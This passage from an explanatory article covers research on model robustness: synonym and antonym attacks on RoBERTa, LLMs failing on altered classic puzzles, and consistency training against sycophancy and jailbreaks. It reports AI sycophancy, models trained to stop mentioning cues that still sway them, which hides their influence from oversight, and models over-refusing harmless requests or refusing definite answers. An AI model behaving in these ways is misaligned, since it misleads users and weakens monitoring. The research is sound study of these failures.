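The table below compares the methods for RoBERTa on MNLI. In the last column, a changed answer counts as a hit after an antonym edit and as a false alarm after a synonym edit.

| Training | Accuracy | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks | d-prime |
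|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% | 0.35 |
| A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% | 0.68 |
| SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% | 0.84 |
| Balanced, separate distances | 87.2% | 27.3% | 38.7% | 0.89 |
| Balanced, with the loss above | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% | 1.04 |

Balanced training cut antonym errors by 23 points but kept only about 3 of the 21 points that SAFER had gained on synonyms. Chen and colleagues present this as a better tradeoff because their method isn't better on both measures.

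SAFER made the model less willing to change its answer, but the d-primes suggest that it also made the model better at telling synonyms from antonyms, which the error rates alone don't show. Balanced training improved discrimination a little further and made the model much more willing to change its answer. These figures are rough because an attacker chose the edits. The test edits also came from the same word lists as the training edits, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with those lists.

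The loss is also limited because it moves the antonym version's representation away from the original's without giving the correct label for the new text. The test doesn't check for the correct label either, since an antonym attack fails whenever the model changes its answer, even to another wrong one. MNLI has three possible answers, so some of the improvement there may be new mistakes. This matters less for the Quora questions, which have only two possible answers. Balanced training cut RoBERTa's antonym errors there from 40.5% to 13.0%, while synonym errors fell from 18.9% to 16.9%.

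### Adding or removing "not"

In a further test, Chen and colleagues turned sentences such as "I can do it" into "I can't do it", or removed an existing negation. As SAFER training reduced synonym errors, the models missed more negations on the Quora questions. On MNLI, the same training had clearly increased antonym errors, but there was no significant tradeoff with negation.

SAFER therefore doesn't make models less responsive to every change in meaning. Its synonym lists may explain this, because they contain words with similar embeddings. Opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings are often similar. If the lists include some opposites, SAFER directly taught the models to ignore swaps between them, but swapping words could not directly teach a model to ignore an added "not". Someone would need to check the lists for opposites to confirm this,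 and it still wouldn't explain the result on the Quora questions.

### Familiar puzzles with new answers

BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards. In larger language models, researchers often look for invariance errors by altering famous puzzles, since the original puzzle and its solution probably appeared many times in the training data.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". One original describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must work out whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a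 yellow one and they all turn maroon.

The unpuzzles were much easier than the originals, but every model did worse on them. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. Four people also checked the models' solutions for material from the original puzzles. They found some in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and in 38 from o1, an earlier OpenAI model. In 22 of those 38, o1 reproduced the original solution almost exactly and got the answer wrong.

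A correct answer can hide the same problem. o1 answered "yes" to the edited chameleon puzzle, but only after working through the original impossibility proof and finding that it no longer applied. It missed the simpler solution of pairing up the purple and yellow chameleons.

*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The leading models solved almost all the originals, but o3 solved only 59.7% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. In one original, three ants on the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide, but several models still answered 3/4.

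Some of these variants are poor tests. The phrase about the ants is odd enough that a reader might suspect a mistake. In another variant, a prisoner must choose between a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. The models chose the lions, explaining that the animals would be dead or too weak to attack. That makes sense in the original, where the lions haven't eaten for three years. The correct choice in the answer key is the fire, because it is in a fireplace, but that is also debatable. The paper reports that people do better than the models but gives no human score.

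### A comparison with people

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, measured human performance. They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg still in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left.

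Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, and 100 people answered six questions each. Four of the results for models, with those for people, were:

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The researchers also recorded whether each answer relied on a trick or took the question literally. Models used a trick on 82.7% of the original riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones, compared with 63.3% and 11.6% for people. If we count looking for a trick as the response, d-prime is about 0.95 for the models and 1.5 for people. People were therefore better at telling when a question had a trick, as well as less inclined to look for one. They were biased too, often taking real riddles too literally. The models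 also differed widely, and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never used a trick on altered riddles.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. The study left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had probably seen many of the riddles. People who know the original well might also give the old answer when someone changes one word. Testing those people separately would show how much of the difference comes from familiarity.

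### Recall, typing errors or weak reasoning

A model that gives the old answer may be recalling the original puzzle, or it may have noticed the change and taken it for a typo. It may also be unable to solve the new problem, even if that problem looks simple. Testing each explanation requires a different control.

Malek and colleagues tested for weak reasoning by rewriting 64 of the unpuzzles in an unfamiliar setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams, but the logic stayed the same and the answer was just as easy.

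| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models in this test did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points. Since the logic hadn't changed, similarity to the famous puzzle must have caused some of the errors. But the models still got 20% to 52% of these supposedly obvious problems wrong in the new setting. Recall can't easily explain those errors, unless the models still recognised the puzzles. Weak reasoning or unclear questions probably explain many of them, and a human score would help separate the two.

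*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) kept the mathematics of classic probability paradoxes but changed the story, which lowered models' accuracy by more than 20% on average. Models therefore seem to solve the originals partly by recognising them. Some stronger models still recognised the disguised versions, so such tests can underestimate the role of memory.

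One of their problems reverses the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door with a sheep behind it, which turns out to be the ordinary one. The host was certain to reveal the ordinary sheep if the contestant had picked the valuable one, but would have done so only half the time if the contestant had picked the car. The valuable sheep is therefore twice as likely to be behind the contestant's door as behind the other closed door, so the contestant should stay. Several models advised switching, which is the answer to the original puzzle.

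Fascendini and colleagues tested recall more directly by giving each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. But memory alone doesn't determine the outcome, since one of these two models solved 86.0% of the altered versions and the other solved 34.6%.

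The typing-error explanation needs a different test, because correcting a user's mistakes is often right. Someone who types a famous riddle with one wrong word may well want the usual answer. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), models answered 158 pairs of simple Chinese problems, both with and without being told that the wording was correct and should be taken literally. In one altered problem, two cars set off in opposite directions from different cities, and the model is asked when they will meet.

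Scores on the altered problems averaged 52 points below scores on the originals without the assurance, and 47 points below that same baseline with it. o1 improved more than most, from 29.9% to 41.0%, but it had scored 86.1% on the originals. Models taking the changes for typing errors therefore seems to explain only a small part of the difference.

The assurance also lowered scores on the original problems by about 3 points on average, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of "fairness" and refused to give a definite answer. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the assurance seems mainly to have replaced one kind of error with another.

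Some altered problems had no solution, and GPT-4.5 recognised only 13.1% of them as unsolvable. This rose to 58.1% when the prompt included both the assurance and an example of another unsolvable problem. The model could evidently identify many of these problems but had treated every question as answerable. A fuller test would check whether the same prompt also makes models reject solvable problems.

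### Noticing a condition and overriding it

A model may also read the new condition correctly and then reason as though it weren't there. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured this separately in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They altered competition mathematics problems and classic puzzles, then had another language model judge from the first 15 paragraphs of each solution whether the model solving the problem had understood the conditions. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. One model took this to mean temporarily infertile and calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence.

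Several of the models could answer either directly or after "thinking", which means writing out a long chain of reasoning first. The results on the puzzles were:

| Model | Understood, no thinking | Understood, thinking | Correct, no thinking | Correct, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | 96.3% | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.2% | 97.4% | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% | 94.1% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
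| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% | 79.7% | 73.3% | 52.8% |

With thinking on, Qwen3-32B understood the conditions more often but solved far fewer puzzles. In at least 59% of its attempts, it appeared to understand the conditions but still got the answer wrong. The true share may be lower, because restating a condition doesn't prove understanding. Even so, careless reading is unlikely to explain these errors.

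Jang and colleagues also tried hints that told Qwen3-32B to trust the wording. Accuracy on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the hint. On the original problems, it stayed within about 3 points of its previous 72.8%. Here, too, some errors seem to come from distrust of the question, but most remained with the hints.

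Cutting the reasoning short had a larger effect. Forcing Qwen3-32B to answer after 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems to 51.5% but lowered its accuracy on the originals to 28.7%. The model needed the extra reasoning to solve the originals, but on the altered problems it gave the model more opportunity to return to the familiar solution.

Other evidence on thinking is mixed. In the study by Yan and colleagues, thinking made little difference on altered problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% with it and 26.8% without it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that o3 solved twice as many variants as GPT-4o, but these are different models, so thinking may not be the reason. In tests by Avena and colleagues, models generally did better on counterintuitive problems when they reasoned first, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored highest, at 84%.

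Fascendini and colleagues tested all nine of their models with thinking turned off, so the low scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on altered riddles may not hold when thinking is on. Developers have also released stronger models since the study appeared in June 2026. Even before those releases, Gemini 3.1 Pro knew the original riddles very well and still answered most of the altered ones correctly.

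## Training language models to ignore cues in a prompt

Users often add an opinion to a question, such as "I believe the answer is B". The opinion is a cue because it points to one answer without giving evidence for it. Language models often switch to the cued answer, even on questions they would otherwise get right. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user sycophancy.

Adding a cue to a question never changes the right answer, unlike adding "not". If the model would have answered correctly without the cue, the cue is a harmless change, and following it is a sensitivity error. But if the model would have answered wrongly, a cue that names the right answer could correct the mistake. The definitions of the two errors don't cover this case because they apply only when the original answer was right. Most tests of sycophancy also leave this case out.

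### What consistency training matches

Consistency training uses pairs of prompts, a clean question and the same question with a cue. It trains the model to respond to the cued prompt as it would to the clean one. Nobody has to write the correct answers, because the model's own behaviour on the clean prompt is the target. The main versions differ in what they match:

| Method | What should be the same with and without the cue |
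|---|---|
| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | The words of the response |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | The model's internal activations |
| Attention consistency training (AttCT) | How each attention head spreads its attention |
| Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) | How often the model gives the cued answer |

BCT first collects the model's responses to the clean questions. It then fine-tunes the model to produce the same responses, token by token, when the cue is present.

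*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced activation consistency training (ACT). ACT reduces the squared distance between a model's activations on a prompt with a cue and the original model's activations on the same prompt without it, averaged over all layers. The loss covers only the matching tokens at the end of the two prompts, after the cue. The idea came from a test on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. When the researchers copied the clean prompt's activations into the model as it processed the cued prompt, it avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying.

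*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttCT. For each token in the text shared by both prompts, AttCT compares how each head distributes its attention with and without the cue. The loss is zero when the two distributions are identical. Gautam and colleagues also tried matching activations inside the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time.

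Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, developed RMCT because BCT also teaches models not to mention cues. BCT trains models on responses to clean questions, which never mention a cue. In the paper's tests, when a cue still changed the answer, models trained with BCT mentioned it less often than models without that training, which makes the remaining influence harder to detect.

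RMCT matches only the final answers. It samples many responses to each prompt and gives each response to the cued prompt a reward:

reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

Here p is the share of responses that give the cued answer when the cue is present, and p_ref is the share when it is absent. T is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shares are 40% and 5%. A response with the cued answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Training therefore makes the cued answer less common until the two shares match, but the model can still mention the cue.

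A model that ignores the cue completely satisfies all four methods. None of them rewards a model for following a cue that is right.

### Gains against sycophancy and their cost

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They measured how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested, and how well it did on the same test without suggestions.

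| Model and training | Avoided the suggested wrong answer | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no extra training | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B, no extra training | 70.4% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B, BCT | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B, ACT | 82.4% | 77.7% |

Gemini, which ran with thinking turned off, was already fairly resistant to cues. BCT raised its resistance by about three points and lowered its accuracy by about one. ACT lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, more than the margin of error, and its 0.7-point gain in resistance was within that margin. Gemma had more room to improve and lost no accuracy. Consistency training can also make models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, though it sometimes makes them refuse harmless requests more often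 too.

BCT trains the model on responses collected in advance, not on the responses it would give now. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) instead used the model's current responses. At each training step, the model answers the cued question. A frozen copy of the original model, given only the clean question, then calculates the probability of each token in that answer. Suppose the cue makes the model give the token "C" a probability of 60%, while the frozen copy gives it 10%. Training reduces the difference in log probability, which here is ln 6, or about 1.8.

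Across three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, 15.4% of responses gave the suggested wrong answer before training, compared with 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. Some of those responses were wrong for reasons other than the cue. On-policy training reduced the part caused by the cue to 1 to 3 percentage points.

The new method also did less damage to other abilities. BCT lowered the scores of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 points on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. On-policy training kept the model's scores within about 7 points of the originals.

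Both studies measure sycophancy only with cues that name a wrong answer. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much and that their tests could have missed a loss of attention to detail.

### Right and wrong cues compared

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested for this directly in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They applied BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT to two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The suggestion was right for 239 of the questions, about 20%.

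Before each experiment, the researchers wrote down what they expected and how they would score the results. Of the 27 outcomes they scored, 14 matched their predictions. The timestamps on these plans come from the researchers' own file, so outsiders can't confirm them, but the paper lists the failed predictions and marks analyses they hadn't planned beforehand as exploratory.

All four methods reduced the effect of the cue used in training. The table shows how often a wrong cue made a model switch from the right answer to the cued one. The second column in each pair averages the results for five other types of cue, such as an earlier answer planted in the conversation.

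| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

RMCT looks best, but on Gemma much of its lead on the other cues came from the trained model's tendency to answer D, which it did on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that usually answers D will seldom follow a cue for A, B or C. Llama had no such strong tendency, and RMCT kept a clear lead there.

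Earlier results suggested better transfer. Gautam and colleagues reported that AttCT cut a cue's effect on new questions from 18.3 percentage points to 0.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this result but noted that the new questions used the same cue wordings as in training.

The central test used questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. Each question appeared once with a cue for the correct answer and once with a cue for a wrong answer that the model hadn't chosen. These are the shares of cues the models followed, when the cue came before the answer options:

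| Model and method | Correct cue, before → after training | Wrong cue, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

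Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Across the eight rows, the drop for correct cues minus the drop for wrong cues ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points.

Before training, the models barely distinguished correct cues from wrong ones. Their d-prime was only about 0.05 to 0.26, counting a followed correct cue as a hit and a followed wrong cue as a false alarm. Training mainly raised the threshold for following either kind. Gemma with RMCT is a partial exception. It followed few cues after training, but a larger proportion of those it followed were correct, and its d-prime rose from about 0.13 to 0.52.

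This test is demanding because a model that gets a question wrong may lack the information to recognise the right answer when someone suggests it. A second comparison should have been easier. It measured responses to wrong cues on questions that the model could answer and to correct cues on questions that it couldn't, so a model could do well by keeping its answer when it was confident and accepting the suggestion when it wasn't.

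Gupta and colleagues had decided to call a method selective if it reduced how often models followed wrong cues by at least 5 percentage points and how often they followed correct cues by at most half as much. No method came close to meeting this standard. The reduction for correct cues was 1.10 to 1.36 times the reduction for wrong cues, and 3.55 times for BCT on Llama, which barely reduced the following of wrong cues in this test. The models had followed correct cues more often at the start, which inflates these ratios. When the reductions are measured proportionally, the ratios excluding BCT on Llama were between 0.84 and 1.06, still far above one half.

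Both comparisons were exploratory. The researchers had predicted only that every method would reduce how often models followed correct cues in every training run, which it did.

The training data help explain the result. BCT trains the model to repeat its own answer to the clean question, even when that answer is wrong and the cue is right. Gemma's own answer was wrong on 144 of the 239 training questions with a correct cue, and Llama's was wrong on 114. On those questions, BCT trained the models to reject the right answer.

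### Moving the cue

Gupta and colleagues also put the same cues at four positions in the prompt. The table shows, for each method, the proportional reduction in how often the model followed wrong cues. A negative number means the model followed them more often than before training.

| Model and method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
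| Gemma, BCT | 95.1% | 88.5% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0% | 79.1% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2% | 78.4% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4% | 91.8% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

All the training cues came before the question, and most of the benefit disappeared when the cue came after the options. The researchers first noticed this pattern on Gemma, so they used Llama to test it. They predicted that every method would be at least 30 points less effective when the cue came after the options than when it came before the question. This was true of BCT, ACT and AttCT, but RMCT's effect fell by only 22.7 points when the cue came just after the options.

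In an exploratory check limited to cues of similar original strength, ACT on Llama still removed 82% of wrong-cue following when the cue came before the options, but 17% when it came after them. The gap therefore doesn't seem to arise because cues after the options were stronger on average. New wordings made little difference when the cue came before the options. The methods seem to have taught the models to discount suggestions in a particular place more than suggestions in general.

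BCT with cues at all four positions helped for cues at the end of the prompt, removing 93.2% of wrong-cue following on Gemma and 55.4% on Llama. But on Llama, the reduction for cues before the question fell from 72.0% to 38.3%. On both models, correct cues still lost more influence than wrong ones.

### The same attention heads still carry the cue

An earlier study by the same group had found a few attention heads through which a cue affects the model's answer. Some attend to the cued letter, and others pass its effect on to the answer. Gupta and colleagues used these heads to test whether training had removed this route or only weakened its effect.

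For cases where a cue still caused an error after training, they reran the cued prompt but replaced those heads' outputs at the answer position with their outputs for the clean prompt. This corrected 84–91% of the remaining errors on Gemma and 60–81% on Llama, compared with 82% and 65% of errors in the untrained models. Doing the same with random heads in the same layers corrected at most about 12%. The researchers had predicted this result for Llama, although they tested only one training run per method. The Gemma figures are exploratory.

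To find where training had its effect, they copied attention weights from the trained models into the original ones, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either block before the cue-carrying heads reproduced 49–73% of the corrections, while copying the layers after those heads reproduced at most 8%. Both methods may therefore work partly by reducing how much of the cue reaches the heads. A cue that gets through because its type or position is new can still change the answer through those heads.

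These results come from small models that answered with a single letter. BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before answering, so larger models that write out their reasoning may behave differently.

### Whether a suggestion without reasons is evidence

How much it matters that correct cues lose influence depends on how much support a cue gives an answer. On one view, nothing is lost, because "I believe the answer is B" gives no reason to prefer B, and a model that switches to B and is right was just lucky. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that we should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer is correct. By that standard, the tests with correct and wrong cues don't measure good judgement, because both kinds of cue had the same wording and the same lack of support.

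The training data also support this view. Only about 20% of the training cues were right, while a random guess on a question with four options is right 25% of the time. A model that learned to ignore these cues had correctly learned that they were unreliable.

On the other view, people who suggest an answer usually aren't guessing. If someone is often right, their suggestion is evidence even when they don't explain it. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives A a probability of 55% and B 45%. A user who is right 80% of the time suggests B. If B is correct, the user suggests it with a probability of 80%, and if A is correct, with a probability of 20%. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of B is

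0.45 × 0.8 ÷ (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2) = 0.36 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 77%

The same calculation for other users gives:

| How often the user is right | Probability of B after the suggestion |
|---|---|
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 77% |
| 95% | 94% |

A suggestion of B from a user who is right half the time leaves the probability of B at 45%, and one from a user who is usually wrong lowers it. The model should switch to B only if the user is right more than 55% of the time, because the model is 55% confident in A. A model that had learned perfect consistency would give B a probability of 45% in every row.

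The example assumes that the user is equally reliable whichever answer is correct and doesn't make the same mistakes as the model. With more than two options, even a user who is right half the time can be informative. If there are four options and this user picks the three wrong ones equally often, they suggest B three times as often when B is correct as when A is.

Both sides can accept this arithmetic but disagree about how reliable a model should assume a user is when the prompt contains no evidence either way. Assuming the user is right half the time is sensible for a two-option test with random cues, but that rate is probably too low for a doctor asking about a diagnosis.

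### When resisting users also means resisting evidence

Training a model to ignore unsupported suggestions could also make it ignore better evidence, even if those suggestions deserve no weight. Shapira and colleagues found signs that current models' responses to the two are linked. They gave four models multiple-choice questions with an added claim and varied its source. The models followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate. When the user and a more trustworthy source suggested different wrong answers, models that switched answers usually chose the more trustworthy source's. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, so trying to please the user doesn't seem to fully explain the behaviour.

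Claude Opus 5 changed its answer to the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so a standard test would rate Opus 5 as much less sycophantic. But Opus 5 adopted the suggestions of a trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. If following the trustworthy source counts as a hit and following the user as a false alarm, d-prime is about 0.2 for Opus 5 and 1.3 for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 therefore distinguished the two kinds of source much better, although it gave in to users too easily.

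Opus 5 may simply have been more confident in its answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore also compared each model with itself, with and without an instruction to resist sycophancy. The instruction mentioned only the user, but it also made models follow trustworthy sources less. Across the four models, this decrease was closely correlated with the decrease in sycophancy (0.87).

Fine-tuning a model to resist unsupported objections can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four open models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. They then tested whether the models would correct a wrong answer when given a relevant note. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to objections 32.9 percentage points less often after training, but it also corrected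 its mistakes 48.9 to 53.7 points less often, depending on who supplied the note.

The tradeoff isn't inevitable. On questions about less well-known people and things, the same training cut how often Llama gave in by 41.9 points and raised how often it corrected its mistakes by about 10. When Ma and colleagues trained each model on both skills together, both improved in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

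### Attempts to make the training selective

Gupta and colleagues tried to fix BCT by changing its training targets. One version used the calculation in the example above to shift the model's answer probabilities towards the cued option, as if the cue were right 80% of the time, and then sampled the target from the result. Another used the correct labels to choose targets. It kept the model's own answer if that was right, used the cued answer if only the cue was right, and dropped questions where both were wrong.

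On Gemma, the changes in how often the model followed each kind of cue were:

| Training | Reduction for wrong cues | Reduction for correct cues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BCT | 30.4 points | 38.4 points | 1.26 |
| Targets that treat the cue as 80% reliable | 19.1 points | 27.6 points | 1.45 |
| Targets based on the correct labels | 22.9 points | 24.3 points | 1.06 |

Both versions preserved more of the influence of correct cues, but only by weakening the training as a whole. It is much as if BCT had raised the models' threshold for following any cue and these versions lowered it again. The researchers had predicted that each version would keep at least half of BCT's effect on wrong cues while halving its effect on correct ones, and both predictions failed. On Llama, neither version clearly reduced the following of wrong cues. A likely reason is that nothing in the prompts showed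 which cues were reliable, so the models could use only their own knowledge of the question.

Other researchers have changed what the training rewards. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2025) found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion. Gupta and colleagues report that the same study also shows that preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, can teach it when to accept persuasion. In another study they describe, the cue was right half the time, and training rewarded correct answers whatever the cue suggested. The resulting models resisted wrong cues without losing accuracy when the cue was right. These methods, like balanced training on synonyms and antonyms or on questions about objects and writing, include cases where ignoring the added information is a mistake.

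*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) includes the missing information in the prompt. In its training data, a source contradicts the model and states its own accuracy. The model should switch to the source's answer only if that accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer, which is the rule from the example. A source that is right 75% of the time should therefore change an answer held with 70% confidence, but not one held with 80%.

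They first trained the model without regard to source reliability, mixing examples of resisting pressure with examples of accepting a source's explanation in varying proportions. As the share of reliable sources that the model followed rose from 0% to 97%, the share of useless sources that it rejected fell from 85% to 0%. Before this training, the model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed 67% of reliable sources and rejected 52% of useless ones. No mixture did well on both measures, and most did worse than the original model.

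Preference optimisation on the examples with stated reliability worked much better, raising the share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%. The model also required a more reliable source when it was more confident in its own answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate the correct responses gave only 50% correct decisions. The preference-optimised model was also less influenced by status. It kept its answer 85% of the time when a senior expert with an accuracy of only 50% disagreed, compared with 44% before training.

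The skill was still somewhat narrow. The model switched only when the source was about 10 percentage points more reliable than necessary. After training on decimals, it could handle percentages (81% correct) but not phrases such as "about 3 of 4 comparable cases" (43%). It also relied on the source's stated accuracy, even when a separate record of the source's past answers contradicted it. A user who falsely claimed to be right 95% of the time could therefore mislead the model, and most users don't state a figure.

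## False alarms and missed hazards in driving systems

A model can select which source to trust by comparing how likely each answer is to be right, but a car's braking system must also account for how much harm each mistake could cause. The car's sensors constantly pick up things that need no response, such as steam, shadows and overhead signs. If the car brakes for them, the car behind may hit it, and if it ignores too much, it will eventually hit something. Here, a false alarm is a response when there is no hazard, and a miss is a failure to respond to a real one.

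### How much evidence a car should require

Suppose the sensors give some evidence e. If correct decisions cost nothing, the car should respond when staying on course has the higher expected cost:

P(hazard | e) × cost of a miss > P(no hazard | e) × cost of a false alarm

Bayes' rule turns this into a rule about the evidence:

P(e | hazard) ÷ P(e | no hazard) > (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × (P(no hazard) ÷ P(hazard))

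The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if there is a hazard than if there isn't. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and one detected object in 10,000 is a hazard. The car should respond if the likelihood ratio is above 1/1,000 × 9,999, or about 10. If only one object in a million is a hazard, the ratio has to be above about 1,000.

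The next table shows what this does to a system that follows the rule perfectly, using the same normal distributions as for d-prime:

| Objects that are hazards | Likelihood ratio needed | Hazards caught, d-prime 3 | False alarms, d-prime 3 | Hazards caught, d-prime 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 98.8% | 23.3% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 76.8% | 1.2% | 97.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 21.1% | 0.007% | 86.8% |

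A detector with a d-prime of 3 misses nearly four in five of the rarest hazards even at the best possible threshold, and even though a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A lower threshold would catch more of these hazards, but the extra false alarms would do more harm than the extra detections would prevent. Reducing the total harm therefore requires a detector that is better at telling hazards from harmless inputs.

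Most of such a system's alarms would still be false. In the middle row, a million objects include 100 hazards. The car catches about 77 of them and raises about 11,700 false alarms, or roughly 150 for each hazard it catches. False alarms at this rate put pressure on developers to make a system less responsive.

How well the rule works depends on how accurately developers estimate the harm from each kind of error and the probability of a hazard, which varies from place to place. A closed lane is rare on most stretches of freeway but likely where a map shows planned roadworks, so a car that has the map should need less evidence there. Waiting can also provide better evidence, but a car at 45 mph travels about 20 metres every second it waits.

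### The crash in Tempe

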